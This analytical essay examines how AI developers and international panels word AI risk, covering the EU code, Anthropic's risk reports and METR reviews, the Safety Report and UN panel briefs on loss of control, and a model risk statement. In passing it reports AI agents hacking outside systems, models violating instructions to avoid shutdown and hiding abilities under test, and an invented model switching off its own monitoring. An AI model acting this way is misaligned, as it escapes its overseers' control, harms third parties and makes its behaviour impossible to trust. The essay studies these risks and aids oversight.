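European rules ask for more than a capability level but do not insist on a number. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers who sign up must estimate both how probable a serious harm is and how severe it would be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or a mixture, and the code gives examples of three forms:

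| Form of estimate | Example in the code | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" or "critical" | One overall grade |
| Matrix in words | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" | Likelihood and severity separately |
| Matrix in numbers | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros | The size of both |

A bare "low" could therefore meet the code's requirement on form. The matrix in words is better because it distinguishes a fairly likely mild harm from an improbable terrible one. Only the numerical matrix, of the three, lets an official compare the risk directly with the cost of a precaution. If a developer put the yearly chance of a harm at 1–2% and the damage at 10 to 20 billion euros, the expected yearly loss would be 100 to 400 million euros.

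Letting developers state probabilities in words is reasonable when nobody can defend a number, since they might invent one if it were required. But the code does not require developers to define those words the same way, so one can use "unlikely" to mean 30% and another to mean 3%.

The code partly makes up for this with other requirements. Developers must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which they will accept, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that tests underestimated a model's abilities. They must also describe foreseeable conditions in which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. The code does not specify how large the margin should be, and AI developers lack the kind of record toxicologists use to set theirs.

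### Grading one's own models

Anthropic had an interest in a reassuring rating, because it sells the models it rates and by late October 2026 had filed to sell shares to the public. The August report also includes a review by its own model, Claude, which may have caught errors but is hardly independent.

Anthropic's account of the hacking incidents shows how emphasis can vary with the audience. The company cited them as a reason to raise its misalignment rating. But according to a list of criticisms quoted by Mowshowitz, it told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Both statements could be true, since a misconfiguration gave the models internet access and the models then did the hacking. Anthropic later backed away from the letter's wording, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company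 could have handled the matter better.

Outside review helps only to the extent that the reviewer is independent and free to publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties would probably disqualify an accountant.

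METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. It rejected the support for one rating, called the support for another far from adequate, and questioned whether models had passed a warning threshold. But it has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a catastrophic risk is high, which is when the company would have the most to lose from publication.

The terms of each review also matter. Anthropic could veto the October review or remove parts of it, but it made no cuts, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested because of material left out of the public version, so readers of the public report had reason to be more reassured than the reviewers were.

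In November, METR had much wider access, but its readers saw less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, a legitimate concern in a race to build powerful AI. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that much of the hidden material could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

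That last detail is valuable because readers learn from it that the confidential evidence would not settle the matter. Saying only that "the evidence is confidential" can make a case sound stronger than it is.

A great advantage of self-assessment is that the company knows things nobody else does. Outsiders could not have corrected the February weapons rating, because they could not discover the gap in the classifier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. His approval was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst facts.

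A company's damaging admissions are stronger evidence than its reassurances, so readers can give the admissions in a risk report more weight than its rating. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to rate the risk "low" whether or not it was, but few reasons to invent an eleven-month failure of its own safeguards. However, if critics punish a company for every fault it discloses and ignore competitors that publish nothing, the next report may contain fewer admissions.

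## How do international scientific panels word AI risk?

Two international panels offer an alternative to companies' ratings of their own models. Bengio and colleagues published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July and a brief on loss of control in September. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, neither report's executive summary grades its findings for likelihood or confidence.

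The two panels overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least three other members of the UN panel advised on the Safety Report. If both call a risk serious, their agreement is stronger evidence than one panel's judgment but weaker than two independent judgments.

### Four plausible futures

A team of more than 30 people writes the Safety Report. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, and so do companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the writers decide what the report includes. They make no policy recommendations. Their glossary defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but has no entry for "likely", "plausible" or "confidence".

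Bengio and colleagues use "plausible" for some of their most important judgements. They apply it to all four of the scenarios for AI in 2030 drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates until AI matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Each scenario has a historical parallel. The parallel for stalled progress is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. Bengio and colleagues find little consensus on which scenario is most likely, so the probabilities could be 25% each, or 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. An official can check whether a plan would work in every scenario, but cannot tell how much to spend on preparing for each.

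The report does give percentages for some narrower questions, such as whether AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. This event is similar to the fourth scenario but not identical. Both figures could count as "very unlikely" in the American intelligence table, so a reader who takes "plausible" to mean a roughly even chance may be far above the forecasters' estimates.

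Events can also show that a percentage was badly wrong, which they can't do for a word like "plausible". Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. By July 2026, the UN panel was reporting a top score of 88% on a version that included harder problems.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticized the first edition for listing risks without saying how complete the list was or how the risks were chosen. The second edition partly answers this by explaining that its scope was narrowed to risks from the most capable systems, which leaves out subjects such as privacy and copyright. It also states that a risk's inclusion does not mean it is likely or severe.

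### What a minister can infer about loss of control

The Safety Report defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given its severity. They do not say how many experts hold each view. The two groups may even agree on the probability. One person could call a 2% chance implausible, while another could think it more than enough to justify precautions against human extinction.

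The report is more useful on how loss of control could happen. AI systems would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an opportunity to do so. Officials can limit the opportunity without knowing the overall probability, for example by keeping AI agents away from power grid controls or preventing them from making payments. This may mean giving up some of the benefits of AI, and a minister would need at least a rough probability to judge whether that was worthwhile.

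A minister can also learn how fast some of the relevant abilities are improving. The length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with 80% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But experts disagree about which abilities, and at what level, would be enough for loss of control, so a minister cannot use the trend to predict when it might happen.

The executive summary says that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Elsewhere, the report says that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that an AI system cannot perform a dangerous task, and that models may hide abilities when they recognise a test. Both statements could be right if the systems fell so far short that even poor tests would show it. There was some evidence for this, since agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing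 power. But the report gives no confidence rating, and it uses only evidence published before December 2025, so a minister who applies the summary's statement to later models is going beyond that evidence.

### What a minister can infer about biological weapons

The passages on biological weapons contain more data. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. This figure compares performance on a test and does not give the probability that the model could help someone make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues say substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI adds to the overall risk, partly because an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

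The report describes the evidence that AI gives novices real help as mixed. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but the report notes that they were small and soon out of date. A newer trial, Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, found "substantial assistance", but it was small too. The report calls it a "real-world" study, although participants only wrote plans. The IPCC's rules would have required the report to rate the strength of this evidence, and "robust" would have been hard to defend.

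The report describes the evidence gaps for each risk and explains why better studies of the biological weapons risk are rare. Realistic experiments could break national laws or international treaties, so researchers test AI on harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. According to the report, it is unclear whether existing tests overestimate or underestimate the danger. A minister should therefore have less confidence in the test results, but has no reason to assume the true risk is higher than they suggest.

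Some of the figures are useful without an estimate of the overall risk. One study found that 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Safeguards on chatbots would not stop people from downloading these open-source tools, which make up about 14% of the best performers. The report also lists measures that a minister can support without knowing how much AI adds to the danger, because they would probably reduce biological risks whether or not AI is involved. One example is developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

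### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly established its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 experts, who serve as individuals, to document scientific consensus and disagreement about non-military AI. The panel says its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell from this which findings some members rejected, or how many did.

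According to the executive summary, the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel gives no probability for "may", but readers will probably infer one. In Kucharski's quiz, the median estimate for "may happen" was 40%. The summary also says there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions, which would be true even if they disobeyed only one instruction in a billion. Its statement that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down is more informative, because it tells readers what happened and where.

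The panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report* uses stronger wording than the report itself. A heading in the report says that AI's capabilities "are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them", which describes the present. According to the web page, the central warning is that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with those capabilities, which suggests that safeguards will never catch up.

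The UN panel is candid about weak evidence. It lists six problems with testing. For example, it says that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It adds that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. These are good reasons for caution, but they apply to the whole field, so readers still have to work out which of the report's findings they weaken most.

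One finding about jobs needed such a warning. The panel reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. It takes this as evidence that AI affects countries differently because their institutions differ. But Bengio and colleagues cite research that found no overall effect on employment in the United States either, and studies in which only younger workers fared worse. The contrast may therefore be between age groups rather than countries.

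### A brief that predicts neither disaster nor safety

The panel published its first thematic brief in September 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), says that the brief does not predict severe loss of control, but does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is good wording for a threat with little direct evidence because it helps prevent "we cannot estimate the risk" from being read as "the risk is low", which is roughly what happened to the Southwood panel's warning about BSE.

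Other parts of the press release are more alarming. It quotes Bengio as saying that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In February, the report he chaired had said that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. A minister might conclude that the danger had arisen in the seven months since.

Some of that change comes from the brief's definition of loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An agent that evaded its operators for a week before they shut it down could meet this definition, but not February's, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is more measured than the press release. It describes the incident as a warning of "one possible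 route" to loss of control and says that the brief gives no probability or date for a severe case.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise how the brief handles disagreement. They quote its statement that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible, others dismiss them as "highly unlikely", and no reliable estimate exists. They argue that this wording only appears neutral and serves to justify concern about a contested catastrophe, when companies' liability for misconduct is already reason enough to act.

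They are right that a government does not need to estimate the probability of extinction to penalise a company whose agents break into someone else's computers. But they also quote the brief's point that some losses may be too large for one firm to cover. If a company could pay at most 100 billion dollars for a disaster that cost 10 trillion, the threat of a lawsuit would reflect only 1% of the damage. How far a government can rely on liability therefore depends partly on the probability of such disasters, for which nobody has an estimate.

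Another weakness of the quoted sentence is that "plausible" and "highly unlikely" can describe the same probability. British intelligence analysts use "highly unlikely" for a chance of about 10–20%, and many people would call a 10% chance of extinction plausible.

Tucker and colleagues also object to describing AI agents as if they were people. The brief says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds, but it later says that agents "willingly" risked losing a reward to benefit their group. Investigators can observe what an agent wrote and did, but "willingly" is an inference, much like Sherman Kent's inference of an airfield's military purpose from its layout, and the brief should have marked it as one. The critics are equally sure of the opposite, calling it well known that such systems categorically lack intentions.

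### Why the panels do not write like the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Approve summaries line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint members, but do not approve findings |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years | About one year | About one year, with briefs in between |
| Likelihood | Terms with numerical ranges | "Plausible", with percentages for some forecasts | "May"; no estimate for severe loss of control |
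| Strength of evidence | Rated, and combined with agreement into a confidence level | Evidence gaps described for each risk | General problems with testing described |
| Expert disagreement | Agreement rated low, medium or high | "Some experts" and "others" | "Some experts" and "others" |

One reason for the difference is that AI panels have to publish more often. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold during a six-year IPCC cycle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the UN panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Writers on short deadlines may have little time to argue over grades. But grades are also more useful in a fast-moving field, because readers need to know which findings are likely to change.

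The lack of shared models better explains the missing likelihoods. Climate scientists can run several models of the same ice sheet and compare the results in metres of sea-level rise. AI researchers have nothing similar for loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues list detailed threat models among the missing evidence. But the lack of models does not explain why the panels leave out ratings of the evidence, which the IPCC requires even for poorly understood processes.

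Those ratings are harder to give when companies hold the data. A panel cannot judge a test it has not seen, though it could rate the published evidence as limited and say why. The Safety Report instead puts an asterisk beside every reference that comes mainly from an AI company. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Their experience may help the panel understand unpublished work, but their jobs also create possible conflicts of interest.

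Negotiation among states explains less of the difference in wording between the IPCC and the AI panels than one might expect. Scientists wrote the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, and EFSA adapted the IPCC's probability terms without having governments approve each sentence, so an independent AI panel could do the same. Negotiation does slow the IPCC. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), countries failed in October 2026 for the sixth time running to agree on when to publish its next reports. The AI panels avoid such delays, but governments may feel less bound by findings they never approved.

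The UN panel may not have settled its methods yet. The IPCC's member governments decide its procedures in plenary, but the resolution that created the AI panel did not specify how the panel should set its own, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. The panel could still adopt a scale for its next annual report, which is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027.

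## What should a statement about an AI threat contain?

Suppose a government can spend $100 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance without the safeguard is *p*, the safeguard prevents an average loss of ½ × *p* × $1 trillion. That is more than the safeguard costs if *p* is above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

Many people would call both a 0.005% chance and a 1% chance "low". The safeguard saves $25 million on average if the chance is 0.005%, which is a quarter of its cost, and $5 billion if the chance is 1%. An official who reads only that "the risk is low" cannot tell whether the assessor would put the chance above or below 0.02%, the point at which the average saving equals the cost.

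Even a rough range, such as 0.1% to 3%, would be enough to decide whether the safeguard is worth its cost, provided the official also knows how well it works. If the safeguard cut the chance by a tenth instead of a half, it would pay for itself only if the chance without it were above 0.1%.

### Can assessors stay out of policy?

Ideally, scientists would estimate the risk and officials would decide what to do about it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the two jobs cannot be fully separated. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject the claim. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free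 of defects.

By this reasoning, a company that declares a model "safe" has made a policy choice. Suppose a clean test result leaves a 4.3% chance that the model is dangerous. Calling it safe might be reasonable if the danger is that it writes rude emails, but reckless if the danger is that it helps someone make a pathogen.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should only state how probable claims are, not accept or reject them. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who vaccinates children needs more assurance than a vet who vaccinates pet monkeys, so no single verdict of "clean" or "not clean" suits both, but each can compare a probability with what is at stake. In the same way, an estimate of 0.1% would justify the $100 million safeguard but not an equally effective one that cost $1 billion,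 which would pay for itself only above 0.2%.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1% has accepted the claim that the probability is 0.1%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that claim either. He seems right, since someone can be 70% sure of rain without proving that 70% is the correct figure. But Jeffrey admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that it did not match ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without probabilities. The argument continues in Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk*, which uses theories of rational belief to defend Jeffrey's reply.

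The philosopher Heather Douglas sides with Rudner. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she writes that, to her knowledge, Jeffrey was the only critic who addressed Rudner's point about accepting a probability, and he did so briefly. Her more persuasive argument is about choices scientists make before anyone calculates a probability. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Other experts later looked at the same slides and counted different numbers of cancers. Scientists have to decide how to classify borderline slides, and routinely calling them harmless makes dioxin look safer.

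Assumptions can matter even more. Douglas reports in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that countries which assumed dioxin had a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries which assumed it had none. The rat study had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to settle whether a safe dose exists.

AI evaluators make similar choices. Suppose they read 1,000 transcripts and find four clear cases of sabotage and 12 ambiguous ones. The rate is 0.4% if they leave out the ambiguous cases and 1.6% if they include them. They can publish both figures and let readers choose, but this kind of solution is not always possible. Douglas gives the example of studies that rely on death certificates, which sometimes list the wrong cause of death. For rare cancers, researchers do not know the error rate well enough to correct for it.

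Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientific advisers have to make value judgements when they communicate with policymakers. For example, an adviser whose estimate runs from 30% to 36% has to choose between "unlikely" and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, and may reasonably ask which choice would do more harm if readers misunderstood it. Printing the numbers makes that choice less important.

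Assessors can't keep values out of an assessment entirely, but they can limit the influence of those values. Douglas proposes in *Values in Science* that assessors may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but must never treat values as evidence. An assessor who dreads a pandemic may demand more tests before calling a model safe, but must not treat that dread as evidence that the model is dangerous.

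Assessors should report a probability, list which of their choices would have changed it if made differently, and let whoever is accountable for the decision judge whether the risk is acceptable. Risk management standards already treat estimating a risk and judging its acceptability as separate steps, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but AI companies mostly apply their own thresholds, and in different ways.

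### Proposals for AI reports

The simplest proposal is to borrow the IPCC's terms and put the number straight after the term, as in "unlikely (20%)". Experiments with climate and intelligence reports suggest that readers understand this better than a separate table of definitions. But the IPCC has only one term for everything below 1%, where the threshold for the $100 million safeguard lies. The number also does not show how good the evidence is. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus in risk science that a probability should come with a judgement of the strength of the knowledge behind it.

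*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller format. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The paper recommends giving executives a chart with four ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence. Agreement counts as high only if the assessors have different incentives, so a unanimous vote among a developer's own staff would not be enough. An evaluator can add a signed statement describing the doubts they explored and the evidence that could prove their conclusion wrong.

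The numerical rating is the weakest part. Barrett and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the probability that a claim is true, such as the claim that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Confidence in this sense is a kind of likelihood, and it can mislead. Suppose "unacceptable" means a chance above 0.02% of losing $1 trillion, and the chart shows 95% confidence that the risk is acceptable. If the chance of that loss would be 2% in the remaining 5% of cases, the overall chance is at least 0.1% (5% of 2%), which is five times the threshold. The official should therefore buy the safeguard despite the 95% confidence.

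High scores are also hard to reach. In an argument with seven parts that must all hold, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each part to get 95% overall. With 90% in each, overall confidence would be 48%. That would not mean a 52% chance that the system is dangerous, because a claim can be true even if one argument for it fails. Barrett and colleagues accept that the method is conservative and consider the scores more useful for comparing arguments than as absolute measures.

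They also suggest that a developer could claim less, for example that the probability of cyber harm above a certain cost is at most a stated percentage. This would be easier to support than a claim of no risk, and an official could compare the percentage directly with the threshold for buying a safeguard.

A third format rates only the evidence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the team rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and had findings that would apply outside the laboratory. The team concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence pointed towards it but had serious limitations.

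These ratings are explicitly not probabilities, but many readers will still take "weakly plausible" to mean "improbable", much as they misread IARC's "probably carcinogenic". "Weak evidence in favour" would be safer wording. The top rating may be impossible to reach for the most dangerous abilities, since responsible researchers may never be able to test them under realistic conditions. Ratings can also depend on how strict the raters are. For models' awareness of themselves and their situation, the result ranged from "highly implausible" under strict scoring to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring.

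*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) instead scores confidence that an action is warranted, not that a claim is true. This is convenient for an official with one decision to make. But "80% confidence that stronger safeguards are warranted" could mean that the harm is likely, that it would be terrible, or that the safeguards are cheap. The score would not help someone who, like Jeffrey's vet, is considering a different measure.

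| Format | Likelihood | Evidence | What an official still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC terms with numbers | Word and number | Not rated | How good the evidence is |
| Barrett and colleagues' chart | Probability that a safety claim is true | Quality of evidence and argument, and agreement | How large the risk is if the claim is false |
| Uuk and colleagues' ratings | None | Strength and direction | How probable the harm is |
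| *The AI Evaluability Gap* | Combined into one score | Combined into the same score | Information for any other decision |

### Building a better statement

None of these formats is enough alone, but a better statement can combine the strengths of several. Ziosi and colleagues found no specific guidance on how to present AI risk estimates usefully while accurately conveying the uncertainty.

A statement about an AI threat should start with an event that people could later agree had or had not happened, such as an AI agent causing at least $1 trillion in damage. The period matters just as much. Suppose the safeguard lasts a year and pays for itself if the chance of disaster that year is at least 0.02%. A 0.1% chance of disaster in that year is five times that level, but a 0.1% chance spread evenly over a century is only 0.001% a year, a twentieth of it. The statement should also name the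 systems it covers, or readers may apply a judgment about last summer's models to next year's.

A statement about an AI threat should give the likelihood as a number followed by a word, because that order helped prevent readers from imagining outcomes beyond the forecast range. A separate sentence should state the assessors' confidence and the reasons for it. Asking experts separately about the evidence for and against a catastrophe, as Lohn suggests, lets readers see whether the assessors have conflicting evidence or hardly any.

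A statement about an AI threat should include the assumptions that could change a decision if wrong, since every assessment relies on too many to list them all. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are close enough to the truth for the decision being made. The assumption that a company's monitoring never fails may be one. Assessors can check by recalculating the risk with the monitoring partly switched off and seeing whether the decision would change.

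The worst credible case is one that assessors can describe a route to and in which they cannot rule out any step. Including it can change the average loss. If one in ten trillion-dollar disasters would instead cost $10 trillion, the average rises to $1.9 trillion, and the safeguard pays for itself at about 0.01% instead of 0.02%. Assessors should state whether their estimate includes this case, so that planners do not overlook it, as some overlooked the worst case for melting ice sheets.

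If any experts dissent, the statement should include their number, estimates and reasons. It should end with a list of findings that would change the judgement, much like the indicators that American intelligence analysts are supposed to name.

Here is how a company might rewrite "the risk is low". The company, its tests and all the numbers are invented.

> We estimate a 0.1% chance (1 in 1,000, or "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale) that an AI agent acting against its instructions will cause at least $1 trillion in damage during 2027. This estimate covers Models A and B as our staff and customers use them now, but not later models. We have low confidence in it because no comparable disaster has happened and our testers found only 12 of the 20 harmful tendencies that colleagues had planted in copies of the models. The main evidence against such a disaster is that neither model can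 work reliably for more than two days without help, and the main evidence for it is that Model B twice switched off its own monitoring. We assume that our monitoring covers every agent. If it covered only half of them, our estimate would be 0.4%. In the worst case we consider credible, agents copy themselves to outside computers and disable power grids in several countries, causing $10 trillion in damage. Our estimate includes this case, but we cannot say how much of the 0.1% it accounts for. The estimate is the median of seven assessors' figures. Six were between 0.03% and 0.5%, and the seventh was 2% because that assessor believes Model B is hiding some of its abilities. We would raise the estimate if an agent evaded our monitoring for more than a day, and lower it if testers found at least 19 of 20 planted tendencies in a new trial. We will review it by 30 June 2027, or before we use a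 more capable model.

An official who read this could buy the $100 million safeguard without deciding which assessor to believe, because it would save $150 million on average even at the lowest estimate, 0.03%. A $5 billion safeguard that also halved the risk would pay for itself only if the risk were above 1%, as only the dissenter believes. The official should therefore hear the dissenter's case before rejecting it.

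### False precision and length

The statement includes a rounded estimate, the spread and the assessors' low confidence to allow for the possible objection that nobody knows enough to write "0.1%". If the assessors cannot defend any range, they should say so and keep the other parts, which would still be useful.

The assessors should also state whether they allowed for the unimagined disasters that Carpenter and colleagues describe, because the event as defined includes them.

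Officials may also treat all estimates as equally reliable. Ziosi and colleagues consider this a particular danger when officials compare different kinds of risk. A table could list a 0.1% chance of an AI disaster beside hydrologists' 0.1% estimate for a flood, which they calculated from a century of river records. Anyone who compiles such a table should include the confidence ratings too.

The rewrite is also far longer than the four words it replaces, and busy people will not read all of it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest one-page summaries that accurately reflect the full argument. The shortest accurate summary here is "about a 0.1% chance in 2027, with low confidence", which would fit in a headline. If the company writes this summary, someone else is less likely to shorten the statement to "low".

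A summary does not ensure that the reader understands the rest. In their 2026 paper, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers record what they do not understand and whether it matters. The researchers also designed tests of whether a decision-maker can explain an argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an adviser could ask a minister what would happen to the 0.1% if monitoring covered only half the agents. The researchers have not yet tried the tests on anyone, but requiring a few such questions before a $100 million purchase seems modest.

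### Secrecy and legal exposure

A statement can leave out details that would help attackers or competitors. A report on biological weapons can describe the worst case by its consequences, such as the number of deaths, without explaining how to cause it. A company can keep its test methods confidential and still publish the likelihood, the confidence level and the number of dissenters. The company should also say whether the confidential evidence made the assessors more or less worried. The public and confidential versions should give the same likelihood and confidence level, unlike the two versions of the American estimate on Iraq.

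Legal exposure may be a stronger reason for companies to stay vague. If a company states a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $1 billion, and after a disaster a lawyer could quote that figure to argue that the company knew the danger and went ahead. The word "low" gives a lawyer less to quote, so a company that publishes numbers could be at a disadvantage if its competitors use only adjectives.

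Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring every developer to use the same format, so that no company would stand out for publishing a number. They could also let companies report the figures confidentially, but then investors, customers and outside researchers could not check them. Legislators could prevent courts from treating an honest estimate as an admission of fault. That would encourage candour, but it could also protect a company that knew about a serious risk and did nothing.

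### Doubt as a tactic

A detailed account of uncertainty gives opponents of regulation more to quote. Douglas recounts that in the 1990s industry paid for a re-examination of the dioxin slides. It found fewer signs of cancer, and officials used it to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. The sponsor's interest was a good reason for independent experts to check the new count, though it did not prove the count wrong.

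An AI company could likewise quote "low confidence" as a reason to delay regulation, while campaigners could quote the $10 trillion worst case as if it were the forecast. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence justifies neither inaction nor short-term alarm, and they recommend investing in better tests.

Tactical doubt is easier to recognise when assessors name in advance the findings that would change their estimate. A critic who thinks 0.1% is too high can ask for the new trial with planted tendencies. If the testers then find 19 of the 20 tendencies, the company has to lower its estimate. If they find only 10 and the critic still holds the same view, the critic was probably not relying on the evidence. The same applies to someone who keeps demanding a ban after a series of good results.

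Even if the company has exaggerated the risk fivefold, the risk is still 0.02%, the point at which the $100 million safeguard breaks even. To show that the safeguard is a waste of money, a critic would have to argue for a lower figure and give evidence for it.
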